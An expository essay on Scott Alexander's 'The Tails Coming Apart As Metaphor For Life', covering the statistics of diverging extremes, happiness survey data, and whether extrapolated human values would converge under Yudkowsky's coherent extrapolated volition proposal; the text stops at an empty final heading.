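# Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life" and the extrapolation of human values

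## The starting point: why the extremes of related measures separate

Scott Alexander published the short essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* on the blog Slate Star Codex on 25 September 2018. He argues that rival moral systems agree about ordinary cases but diverge sharply about extreme ones, because people fitted all of them to the same ordinary cases. Readers have since applied the argument to debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The question is whether such a system would have a single set of human values to act on in situations that no human has ever faced. The essay names no particular plan for having AI act on human values. It begins with a fact about statistics.

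Alexander's starting point comes from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong signed "Thrasymachus". The tails of a distribution are its very high and very low values. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. Lewis observed that when two measures are correlated but not perfectly, the highest scorer on one is rarely the highest scorer on the other.

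Height helps in basketball, for example, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. Elite tennis players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time.

### The ellipse

Lewis first explains this by plotting two correlated measures against each other, with one point per person. The points form roughly an ellipse tilted upward to the right. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse thinner, but as long as r is below 1, its upper right end stays rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest point.

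For two normal (bell-curve) measures on the same scale with correlation r, the ellipse's extreme points can be calculated exactly. If the ellipse extends a distance c to the right of its center, its rightmost point is only r·c above the center, and its highest point is only r·c to the right of it. With r = 0.5, the rightmost point is half as far above the center as the highest point. The ellipse is a line of equal density and some people fall outside it, as Lewis notes, so it shows the shape of the crowd but doesn't limit where individuals can fall.

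In the ellipse, the extremes separate even though more of one measure goes with more of the other, on average, throughout the range. The separation therefore doesn't require that too much of a trait does harm, though that explanation comes to mind more readily. For example, very tall players may lose agility, and a player who works only on the serve may neglect the rest of the game. Lewis expects hidden trade-offs like these to be common. But the tallest people are not the heaviest either, and the fastest runners are not the best footballers, and it would be odd if every such pair had its own trade-off.

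Selection can even make two measures appear to trade off when they don't. A commenter on Lewis's post gives the example of American school admissions tests. Mathematical and verbal scores rise together across the population, but they tend to be negatively correlated within a single school, because each school admits students with similar totals. A student at that school with a very high mathematical score probably has a lower verbal one.

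### A worked example

To show the mechanism, Lewis supposes that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits count equally, are independent of each other, and are normally distributed. Each is measured in standard deviations (SD) from the average. A person's wealth is the sum of the two scores, so more of either trait always means more wealth.

Suppose ten people score +4 SD on intelligence and around 500 score +3 SD. If intelligence and conscientiousness are uncorrelated, both groups average zero on conscientiousness. But the highest conscientiousness score expected in a group rises with the group's size. Gwern (2016), in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, puts the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution at 1.54 SD, and for 500 draws the figure is about 3.0.

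| Group | Intelligence | Best conscientiousness to expect | Wealth of its richest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | +4 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| 500 people | +3 | +3.0 | 6.0 |

The richest person therefore has about a three in four chance of coming from the larger, slightly less intelligent +3 group. Even so, a randomly chosen member of the +4 group is richer than a randomly chosen member of the +3 group roughly three times in four. The similarity between the two odds is a coincidence.

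Going further down the scale helps only up to a point, because the groups keep growing but the loss in intelligence eventually outweighs the gain from numbers. A population of about 300,000 is large enough to contain ten people above +4 SD. The richest person in it will on average be about +3.3 SD on both traits, while the most intelligent will be at about +4.6 SD in intelligence.

In basketball, a much larger pool of players may make up for a lower average height. Another commenter estimated that the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest Americans of playing age would be about as good as the ten best among the next 100,000, who are about four inches shorter on average.

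### Regression to the mean

The same setting yields a formula for the typical case. If X and Y are normal measures in standard units with correlation r, then the average Y among people who score x on X is

E[Y | X = x] = r·x

For r between 0 and 1, the predicted value of Y, r·x, is closer to the average than x is, which is regression to the mean. The gap between x and the prediction, (1 − r)·x, grows in proportion to x. Likewise, people with extreme Y are on average less extreme on X.

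Lewis's post gives a geometric version of the formula, in which each measure is an arrow and the prediction depends on the cosine of the angle between them. Lewis mistakenly equates that cosine with R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. As a later comment points out, the cosine equals r. When r = 0.5, the angle is sixty degrees and a score of +4 SD on one measure predicts +2 SD on the other. Lewis attaches that prediction to an R-squared of 0.5, which means r = 0.71 and a prediction of +2.8 SD. The difference is considerable, because about one person in 44 exceeds +2 SD and only about one in 400 exceeds +2.8 SD.

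Lewis's own toy model confirms the correction. In it, intelligence accounts for exactly half of the variation in wealth. People 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence have an average wealth of 4 units. The standard deviation of wealth is the square root of 2, or about 1.41 units, so their average wealth is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

Regression alone would not change the ranking, because if everyone's Y were exactly r·x, people would be in the same order on Y as on X. Scatter around the prediction, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), lets one of the many people with lower X overtake the person with the highest. This scatter is no larger at the top than elsewhere. One objection in the comments was that the tails are not special, since any narrow band of X, even in the middle, shows a weaker correlation than the whole population. Lewis accepted that this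 account and the one in the post are nearly equivalent.

### How fast the extremes separate

Gwern used simulation to estimate how strongly two normally distributed measures must correlate for the top scorer on one to have an even chance of being top on the other. The required correlation is about r = 0.78 among 10 people and about 0.91 among 100. Few correlations in the social sciences are that high.

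Some share of the top fraction q of scorers on X, say the top 1%, is also in the top fraction q on Y. If the two measures are jointly normal with any correlation r below 1, that share goes to zero as q shrinks. Sibuya established this in 1960, and *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2024) also gives the rate. Apart from a slowly changing factor, the share falls like q^((1 − r)/(1 + r)). With r = 0.5 the exponent is one third, so making the top group a thousand times smaller cuts the share roughly tenfold.

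As the number of people n grows, the chance that one person ranks first on both measures goes to zero. For positive r, it falls more slowly than 1/n, which is the chance if the measures were unrelated, so the relative advantage over pure luck keeps growing. Gwern writes that the chance approaches 1/n, but Gwern's simulated figures for r = 0.25 already show this growing advantage: 18% against 10% for ten people, and 11% against 5% for twenty. The correlation remains informative at the top, but it becomes too weak to pick out one winner from so many candidates.

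### When the extremes stay together

Sibuya's result requires the two measures to be jointly normal, not just normal individually. Müller (2026), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, isolates the difference by comparing two pairs of measures that are all individually normal and have about the same overall strength of association within each pair. One pair is jointly normal with r = 0.8. The other pair is linked by a copula, a function that describes how two measures depend on each other, apart from the shape of each one's distribution. Müller uses a Gumbel copula, in which high values tend to occur together.

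The share of top scorers on one measure who are also top scorers on the other then works out as follows.

| Top group | Unrelated measures | Jointly normal, r = 0.5 | Jointly normal, r = 0.8 | Gumbel, matched to r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 32% | 56% | 69% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 13% | 38% | 67% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 67% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

Statisticians call the number in the last row the coefficient of upper tail dependence. Someone who saw only the middle of the two distributions on the right could easily mistake one for the other and be badly wrong about the extremes. Müller recalls that this happened in finance. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a normal copula, which treats extreme losses on different loans as nearly independent. House prices then fell across the United States, and borrowers in many regions defaulted at once.

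A blog post from May 2026, *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, sets out conditions under which extremes "couple" in this way. LessWrong automatically rejected its copy of the post under a rule against work written with the help of language models. According to the post, something must connect the measures at the top, such as a shock that hits both, a common cause, or feedback by which success on one raises the other. Heavy tails, where very large values are much more common than under a bell curve, are not enough, because two independent heavy-tailed measures have no tail dependence. The post's main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose bodybuilding titles led to film roles and whose film fame helped in his race for governor of California.

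The conditions are sound, but the post's evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The post counts about 50 people who reached the elite in two unrelated fields, where chance would give about one. That excess does not require tail dependence. If the two measures were jointly normal with a correlation of only about 0.25, the number of people in the top 100,000 of the world's 8 billion on both would also be around fifty times the chance figure. The excess is much larger for people with three or four careers, and feedback is a more natural explanation there, though the fields were chosen after the fact, as the post acknowledges.

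In a simulation in the comments on Lewis's post, a commenter drew the predictor from a very heavy-tailed distribution and added normal noise to get the outcome, so the same heavy-tailed values contributed to both measures. Extreme predictor values then identified extreme outcomes very well. Lewis replied that the predictor varied so much more than the noise that the plot was practically a straight line. If the noise had been heavy-tailed instead, it would have produced the largest outcomes. Whether extremes separate therefore depends on what produces the largest values, which cannot be determined from r alone.

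### Separation without conflict

A predictor is still useful even when the top scorer on it does not have the best outcome. Lewis points out that the charity that looks best is probably not the best, but it remains the best bet because nobody knows which of the others is better. Similarly, one should still bet on a man of 6 feet 11 to be better at basketball than a man of 6 feet 4. Gwern warns against concluding that a trait is irrelevant because the person with the most of it did not win. In a large enough group, this will happen even if the trait and the outcome correlate at r = 0.9999.

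If X and Y are positively correlated and jointly normal, the expected value of Y keeps rising with X, however high X gets. With r = 0.5, the top scorer on X out of a million people has an expected score on Y of about +2.4 SD, higher than 99% of the population. Someone who cares only about Y would be disappointed not to have found the very best person, but still very pleased with the choice. The highest X would be bad for Y only if expected Y started to fall beyond some level of X, as in the trade-off explanations that Lewis found unnecessary. A correlation measured over ordinary cases cannot rule that out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

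## Alexander's argument: moral systems fitted to ordinary cases

Alexander first applies the statistical observation to happiness, after reading an article on happiness research. If researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come out happiest. If they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries lead, and if they ask how meaningful life feels, African countries do. Australia does very well if happiness is measured by low rates of depression.

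Alexander concludes that the word "happiness" covers several properties that usually go together, and that when they don't, it is no longer clear who is happier. He doesn't conclude that the word is empty, since nearly everyone would agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

### The happiness rankings today

Newer surveys support the general pattern but not all of Alexander's examples. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), part of the World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by life evaluations that Gallup collected from 2023 to 2025. Finland is first at 7.76 out of 10, followed by Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica. Costa Rica's fourth place, with a score of 7.44, is the highest any Latin American country has reached, so the contrast between Latin America and the Nordic countries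 is weaker than it was. The researchers measure positive emotion by how many people laughed, enjoyed themselves, or did or learned something interesting the day before. Six of the top ten countries on that measure are Latin American, and only one is in Western Europe.

Australia is a less convincing example. *Demographic variation in symptoms of depression and anxiety* (Bradshaw, Shiba and colleagues, 2026) used the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 203,000 people in 22 countries, and found substantial symptoms of depression in 14% of people in Poland, 24% in Australia and 50% in the Philippines. Seven countries had lower rates than Australia.

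*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found lower scores for meaning in richer countries, as Alexander's account would suggest. But Indonesia scored highest, above all five African countries in the study. Both teams warn against reading such results as exact rankings, because people in different cultures may understand the questions and scales differently.

Indonesia is now a better example than any of Alexander's. It ranks 87th for life evaluation, but in Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, which has data for 2024, it has the largest share of people who smiled or laughed a lot the day before, at 92%. It also has the highest life satisfaction of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study, although 13 of the others rank above it on Gallup's very similar-sounding life evaluation question. There was already a gap in 2009 to 2019,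 the period covered by *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, where Indonesia is 10th on a broad index of flourishing and 89th on life evaluation.

Even within positive emotion, the top country in Gallup's data depends on the question. Denmark ranks first for enjoyment, Indonesia for laughter, and Senegal for having learned or done something interesting. Alexander expected this because he thinks each component of happiness is made up of further components.

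Helliwell and colleagues also partly explain the split. With factors such as social support and health held constant, doubling a country's income per person is associated with a life evaluation about 0.2 points higher, but with no detectable difference in positive emotion. Countries with more positive emotion still tend to have higher life evaluations, other things equal. Different countries top the two rankings partly because income affects the two measures differently, though Afghanistan is last on both.

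### Concepts as classifiers

Alexander traces the disagreement to the way people learn words. He imagines a child who sees the millionaire and hears her father call him happy, then sees the prisoner and hears her mother call him sad. After enough examples, she can use the word. But the examples don't show her whether happiness means judging one's life to be good or feeling positive emotion, because the two always went together. If she then meets a Finn who judges their life to be good but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican with the reverse, she will still have an opinion about who is happier. Alexander guesses that her answer depends on random variation in her starting point.

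In machine-learning terms, the child has learned a classifier (a rule for sorting cases) from labeled examples, or training data. Suppose Finland scores 9 for life evaluation and 6 for positive emotion, Costa Rica scores 6 and 9, and North Korea scores 2 and 2 (these numbers are invented). Two people weight the measures in opposite ways.

| Country | Life evaluation | Positive emotion | Happiness with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Happiness with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
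|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9 | 6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Costa Rica | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| North Korea | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both people put North Korea last, as would anyone who gave both measures positive weight, because it is lower on each. They disagree about first place because each of the other countries is ahead on one measure. Such disagreements can also arise in the middle of the scale, but they can be larger at the extremes. Countries with scores of (5, 4) and (4, 5) would divide the same two people, with a gap of only 0.4 points instead of 1.2.

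The weights are a simplification. Alexander thinks the ordinary concept of happiness doesn't distinguish between its components, so he doubts that anyone could identify the objectively correct weighting. A commenter on LessWrong thought the problem might be more basic, because people may care about something that doesn't exist in the form they imagine. The commenter borrowed the example of a robot that models the world as a grid of colored cells and has the goal of removing the blue ones. Since the world is not such a grid, it is unclear what achieving that goal would mean.

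Experiments confirm that machine-learning models can learn different rules from the same examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of altered photographs, such as pixelated ones.

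Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis studied a case closer to Alexander's in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, first released in December 2024. They trained language models on tasks such as turning statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary verb both turn "The dog has eaten" into "Has the dog eaten?", but the two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking has eaten." Models trained on the same data from different random starts sometimes learned different rules, especially when the data had intermediate diversity and complexity.

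These results support Alexander's claim that the same examples can fit more than one rule, and that chance can then determine which rule is learned. They don't establish that people learn morality this way, because children share a biology, and often a culture, that may push them toward the same rule. A pixelated dog is still a dog, so engineers can correct an image classifier by adding labeled examples of the new kind. Ethics also differs in that nobody can label the unfamiliar cases without already favoring one of the competing rules.

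### From happiness to morality

Alexander then says that his real subject is morality. He borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's terms Mediocristan, for cases that resemble the training data, and Extremistan, for cases beyond it. In Mediocristan, it hardly matters which moral system someone holds. Utilitarians judge acts by the well-being they produce, deontologists judge them by rules, and religious believers look to God, but all of them condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity.

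Alexander thinks a moral system sounds plausible largely because it fits cases like these. If so, the systems' agreement on such cases is weak evidence that they share a deeper truth, since people would have rejected any system that got them wrong.

Alexander writes that utilitarianism, taken far enough, would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin. Religious morality would have everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and deontology would make everyone a libertarian. These are caricatures, and each fits only some versions of its theory. Utilitarianism leads to the rats if pleasure is the only good, but not if friendship or knowledge also counts. Deontology leads to libertarianism only if its rules are mainly about property and consent.

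But versions of the same theory can also diverge, so pointing to other versions doesn't remove the problem. Alexander notes that utilitarianism works well as long as it is hard to create and destroy people. Once it becomes easy, some utilitarians would create as many happy people as possible, while others would prevent suffering by creating nobody.

### Why Alexander turns to a train map

Alexander then doubts his own metaphor. In the ellipse, people with the strongest grip still have fairly strong arms. But a religious believer would find a universe of nervous tissue in constant euphoria abominable rather than merely second-best.

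He replaces the ellipse with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger traveling between those stations can take any of them. The lines split after West Oakland. The Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

If the ellipse were right, a believer living in the utilitarian's ideal world would be disappointed but still quite well off. On the train map, the believer ends up far from where they wanted to go. Lewis's statistics cannot produce that result. The classifier account can, because two rules that match on familiar cases may differ by any amount elsewhere.

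Two invented scoring rules, f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 0.01x³, differ by at most 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 10, f gives 10 and g gives 0. At x = 20, f gives 20 and g gives −60.

No one can tell from familiar cases alone whether two moral systems behave like f and g, so Alexander relies on how people react when they imagine the extremes. Some of those extremes may not be far off. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the essay should be a metaphor for "Earth since 1800," because technology keeps creating moral questions, such as those about factory farming, that older societies never faced.

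### Guzey's objection to the diagrams

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey argues that Alexander's diagrams could just as easily support the opposite conclusions. Alexander treats the components of happiness as positively correlated, but Guzey argues that meaning and positive emotion are perfectly negatively correlated, because the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal. He quotes a chief executive who feels both crushing stress and a sense of purpose.

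But Guzey also quotes a veteran who loved the Vietnam War, and he draws another diagram in which meaning and enjoyment don't conflict. He argues more broadly that nobody can survey every way of living, so people choose the examples that fit their story.

The survey data count against a perfect negative correlation. In the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesia has the highest average for both happiness and meaning. The study also has evidence about individuals. Its flourishing index, without the questions about money worries, combines ten questions, including two about happiness and two about meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues report that the index's Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the questions rise and fall together, is at least 0.82 in 19 of the 22 countries.

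If happiness and meaning were perfectly opposed, those four answers would cancel out in the total. Even if the other six answers moved in perfect step, and all ten varied equally, alpha could be no higher than

(10/9) × (1 − 10/36) ≈ 0.80

A weaker negative correlation is still possible, since alpha is calculated from all ten questions together. The happiness questions ask about life satisfaction and people's usual happiness, not momentary emotion. General surveys also include few company founders or soldiers in combat, so Guzey may be right about very intense lives.

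Guzey's objection to the moral diagram is stronger. Alexander plots acts by how good they are according to utilitarianism and according to Christianity. Guzey adds to the diagram until it supports the opposite conclusion. He admits his version makes no sense but asks whether it makes any less sense than the original. Nobody has a representative sample of all possible acts, so the correlation between two moral systems has no definite value.

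This undermines the ellipse as evidence about morality, but Alexander gives up the ellipse later in the essay. His classifier argument depends on moral systems that agree on some familiar cases, are based on different rules, and conflict in other possible cases. It doesn't require a correlation.

Guzey's criticism is stronger against the claim that ordinary morality is mostly uncontroversial, because whether that is true depends on which cases one picks. Theft and charity fit Alexander's argument, but abortion and eating meat are also familiar, and people disagree sharply about them.

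Guzey withdrew two other arguments after Reddit readers persuaded him they were bad. One was that no numerical scale can represent a morality in which a single eternal sin outweighs any amount of good. The other was that Christianity gives some acts, such as a walk in the woods, no moral value at all. Both were objections to the diagram's axes, which the train map doesn't have.

### Conflict within one person

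Alexander uses the train map to make two claims. The first is that people diverge from each other. Someone who has learned to follow the Red Line and someone who has learned to follow the Green Line agree as far as West Oakland, then want to go to different places.

The second is that a single person can be torn between moral systems. Alexander says he feels he should follow the Red, Green and Yellow Lines all at once, which is possible only while they share a track. If repugnance reflects how badly an outcome violates a person's principles, Richmond will feel awful because it is far from the Green Line, and Warm Springs because it is far from the Red Line.

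Either claim could be true without the other. People might want very different futures and each be delighted with their own, in which case they could try to bargain or divide the territory. But if Alexander is right about himself, he would dislike every pure option even if he could choose alone.

For such conflicts, one LessWrong commenter cautiously proposed scaling the moral systems so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the option whose lowest expected score on any of them is highest. If something like the present world remains available, the chosen option should be no worse than that by any of the systems. This rule means giving up most of what any single system could achieve. Another commenter refused to choose between repugnant extremes and wanted to steer the world away from situations that force such choices.

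A commenter called Paul based an objection on the disgust. Alexander had written that finding a morality for extreme futures is harder than finding "the Real Moral System That We Actually Use." Paul asked why people wouldn't be indifferent to either extreme if they had no such system.

Another commenter, gjm, answered by separating instinctive reactions from considered judgments. People may recoil more from killing cute animals, then decide on reflection that cuteness shouldn't matter. Similarly, someone could be disgusted by both extremes and still have no considered judgment about them. Someone replied that moral judgments must come from somewhere. gjm agreed, but said a person's answer might depend on their mood or other irrelevant details. If so, it would be misleading to say they had a real opinion on the question.

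Another suggestion in the thread was to give the person plenty of time, information and arguments. On this view, any conclusion they reach is their actual moral judgment, and if they reach none, they judge the options to be incomparable. gjm noted that judging options incomparable is different from judging them equally good. Someone might be unable to rank an empty world against either of two populated worlds, yet clearly prefer the populated world with the higher ratio of happy to miserable people. If both populated worlds were exactly as good as the empty one, they would be as good as each other, which contradicts that preference. In the end, gjm thought the remaining disagreement was only about terminology.

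Paul is right that the disgust must have a source, but the source need not be a system that ranks every outcome. Alexander's wish to follow all the lines at once is enough to explain the disgust, because neither extreme can satisfy that wish. Disgust at both extremes is evidence that a person's values rule out some outcomes, but not that they identify a best one.

### Who has the problem

Alexander limits the problem to ethical subjectivists like himself. They hold that moral claims depend on people's own conceptions of morality, so a conflict within those conceptions may have no resolution. He tells ethical naturalists, who believe that moral facts exist and are facts about the natural world, to "just do the thing that's actually ethical."

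This makes things sound too easy for the naturalist, who still has to find out what is ethical. If the naturalist tests theories against intuitions about familiar cases, several theories will pass, just as they do for the subjectivist. The naturalist can at least say that one of them may be correct, even if nobody knows which, whereas for the subjectivist there may be no correct answer about extreme cases unless further reflection would lead people to one.

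## Would human values converge if extrapolated?

People who disagree about extreme cases today might agree if they learned more and thought for longer. Extrapolating someone's values means working out what they would want in situations they have never faced, or what they would want after more learning and thought. The best-known plan for building AI on this idea is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligence would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

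### The definition of CEV

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A, so his decision is to ask for box A. But his "volition" is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

One fact is enough to extrapolate Fred's wish about the boxes. For harder questions, the definition imagines four changes to people:

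- **They know more.** They have the relevant facts, such as where the diamond is.
- **They think faster.** They find solutions they would prefer but have not yet thought of. Yudkowsky also counts thinking more intelligently under this heading.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his wish if the hatred faded. Killing Steve is then not part of Fred's volition.
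- **They have grown up further together.** The extrapolation includes people's influence on each other, since nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.

Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts on the results where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes support each other. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires should count and whether the AI should rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

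Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

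Two of these terms fit Alexander's examples well. The child whose idea of happiness depends on random variation in her starting point is an example of spread. Alexander's expectation that he would feel awful at the end of either train line is an example of muddle.

### What the AI does when wishes conflict

The word "coherent" limits what the AI may act on and is not a prediction that people will agree. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that a single moral theory was waiting for everyone to discover it. Where the AI can't predict humanity's course, it should leave options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should refer the problem to a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. The designers could try extrapolating to a different distance or reordering the steps, but they must not force an answer.

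Coherence also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose people's very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

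He came to see CEV mainly as a way to ask people's extrapolated selves what should replace it. Until it was replaced, it might provide only "emergency first aid." Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, likewise limits the AI to what most extrapolated people would predictably want. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, for example, even if they agreed on little else.

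Agreement would not guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. As one safeguard, he discussed a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it.

### How Alexander's essay bears on CEV

Alexander writes in the 2018 essay that people's moral intuitions "hopelessly diverge" when they discuss how to arrange the world after the Singularity, when humanity would be all-powerful. He does not mention CEV in the essay, but readers have applied his argument to it.

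The essay's claim is about people as they are now, applying their existing concepts to extreme cases. CEV would improve people before asking them. The essay refutes CEV only if the improved people would also disagree, and on so many questions that the AI would have little left to act on.

Learning more might not remove all of the difficulty. The child could learn everything about the Finn's and the Costa Rican's brains and still have no fact that settles which of them is happier. But reflection can also change the rule she uses to judge happiness. She might decide that positive emotion matters more than she had thought, or that the question is not worth asking. The hypothesis of convergence on reflection is that people who start with different values would reach similar ones after enough information and thought.

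Alexander later wrote about CEV in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a 2025 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. It discusses an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written specification of its values. Alexander considers candidates for the highest authority in such a document, including the AI company, the government and the moral law. On CEV, he writes "Sure, why not?" and suggests telling the model to think hard about what humanity's CEV would be and then do that.

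In the same post, Alexander raises his 2018 worry again, this time about an AI that follows the moral law. He says that morality may be "incoherent at sufficiently high power levels," so that such an AI would do incoherent things. He doesn't raise this against CEV, though it seems to apply there too. His suggestion also drops Yudkowsky's main safeguard, which was that the system should stop if there was no coherent answer to find. Alexander expects that a language model will "come up with something."

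### The case for convergence

One argument for convergence is that human minds are built alike, which Yudkowsky defended in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complex biological machinery depends on many genes working together, so it can evolve only if nearly every member of the species has those genes. In an example from the LessWrong article *human universal*, one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. The same reasoning applies to brains, and people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. If moral judgment comes from shared machinery, two people who disagree about a moral question may be making different mistakes, and might agree if they both reasoned well.

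This makes human convergence much more likely than convergence between humans and an arbitrary alien species. But people who share the same machinery could still reach different conclusions, just as the identically designed language models in *Sometimes I am a Tree* didn't always learn the same rule. The evolutionary argument also allows for small differences between people, which may be enough to make their values diverge in extreme cases.

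Another argument is that much moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Yudkowsky adds that when an AI combines everyone's wishes, hatreds tend to cancel out because they oppose each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. The strength of the argument from factual mistakes depends on how much disagreement would remain once everyone had the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that some theorists give special weight to disputes among philosophers, who have already reflected systematically.

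Moral realists have a further reason to expect convergence. They believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, so better judges might agree about ethics for the same reason that better astronomers agree about planets. Yudkowsky didn't expect to find a moral argument that would persuade every open-minded person, but if one exists, CEV should find it. The AI still might not act on a moral truth that people today would find incomprehensible, because such a truth lies at a long distance, where Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be most reluctant to impose anything.

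### The case for divergence

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think it is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

Like Alexander, they think present agreement is misleading. People with very different values all want health, wealth and autonomy, because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, each can optimize lives for what they ultimately value. The first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a poor result.

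They also imagine two moral views as prioritized lists of improvements. Both lists might start with curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Eventually the shared items run out, and the best future on one list may rule out the best future on the other.

Social pressure hides some of the disagreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A powerful group with less need to cooperate might not give way.

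MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same place and each walk 10 meters are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. A more formal version models moral views as random walks, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. Walking 16,000 times as long (roughly the ratio of 100 miles to 10 meters) would make the expected distance only about 127 times as large.

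The comparison shows that closeness today is weak evidence of closeness later, but not that views will separate, because it leaves out anything that might pull them together. The dispute is over whether such a pull exists, and even a weak one would make a large difference. If each step also took the walkers 1% of the way back toward a common point, the expected distance between them would level off at about what walkers without this pull reach after 50 steps.

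They argue that if subjectivism is true, there are no moral facts to draw people together, so values could converge only because of what people share. They doubt that this is specific enough. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, a problem Joe Carlsmith had explored in 2021. CEV lets people's own wishes guide the extrapolation, so people who want to reflect differently may reach different values without anyone making a mistake.

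One reply is that people might, after reflection, want other people's preferences to be satisfied too. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that both parties will have changed enormously by then. They compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

Some of their other arguments matter less for CEV. They point out that many people don't want to reflect on their values, or would reject what their more reflective selves recommended. CEV is meant to work out what people would wish on reflection, even if they never reflect. But if someone would still reject a wish after hearing the arguments, it is at least not a short-distance one.

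### How much agreement is enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a higher standard than Yudkowsky. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even if two people agreed on nearly everything, the future one of them chose could lack most of that value in the other's view.

Suppose one group assigns a value of 100 to a universe full of bliss, and another assigns 100 to a universe full of worship. Both assign 1 to the present world with disease and poverty eliminated, and 0 to human extinction. An AI that acted only where they agreed could prevent extinction and end disease and poverty. That would be an enormous achievement by today's standards, but it would have only 1% of the value either group assigned to its ideal universe. CEV could therefore still meet these urgent needs even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about divergence.

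MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. This is different from the probability that values will converge, because an expected value of 5% could mean a 5% chance of the best possible future and a 95% chance of a worthless one, or a guaranteed future that is 5% as good as the best. The estimate also accounts for possible compromise between groups with different values.

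### Evidence from philosophers

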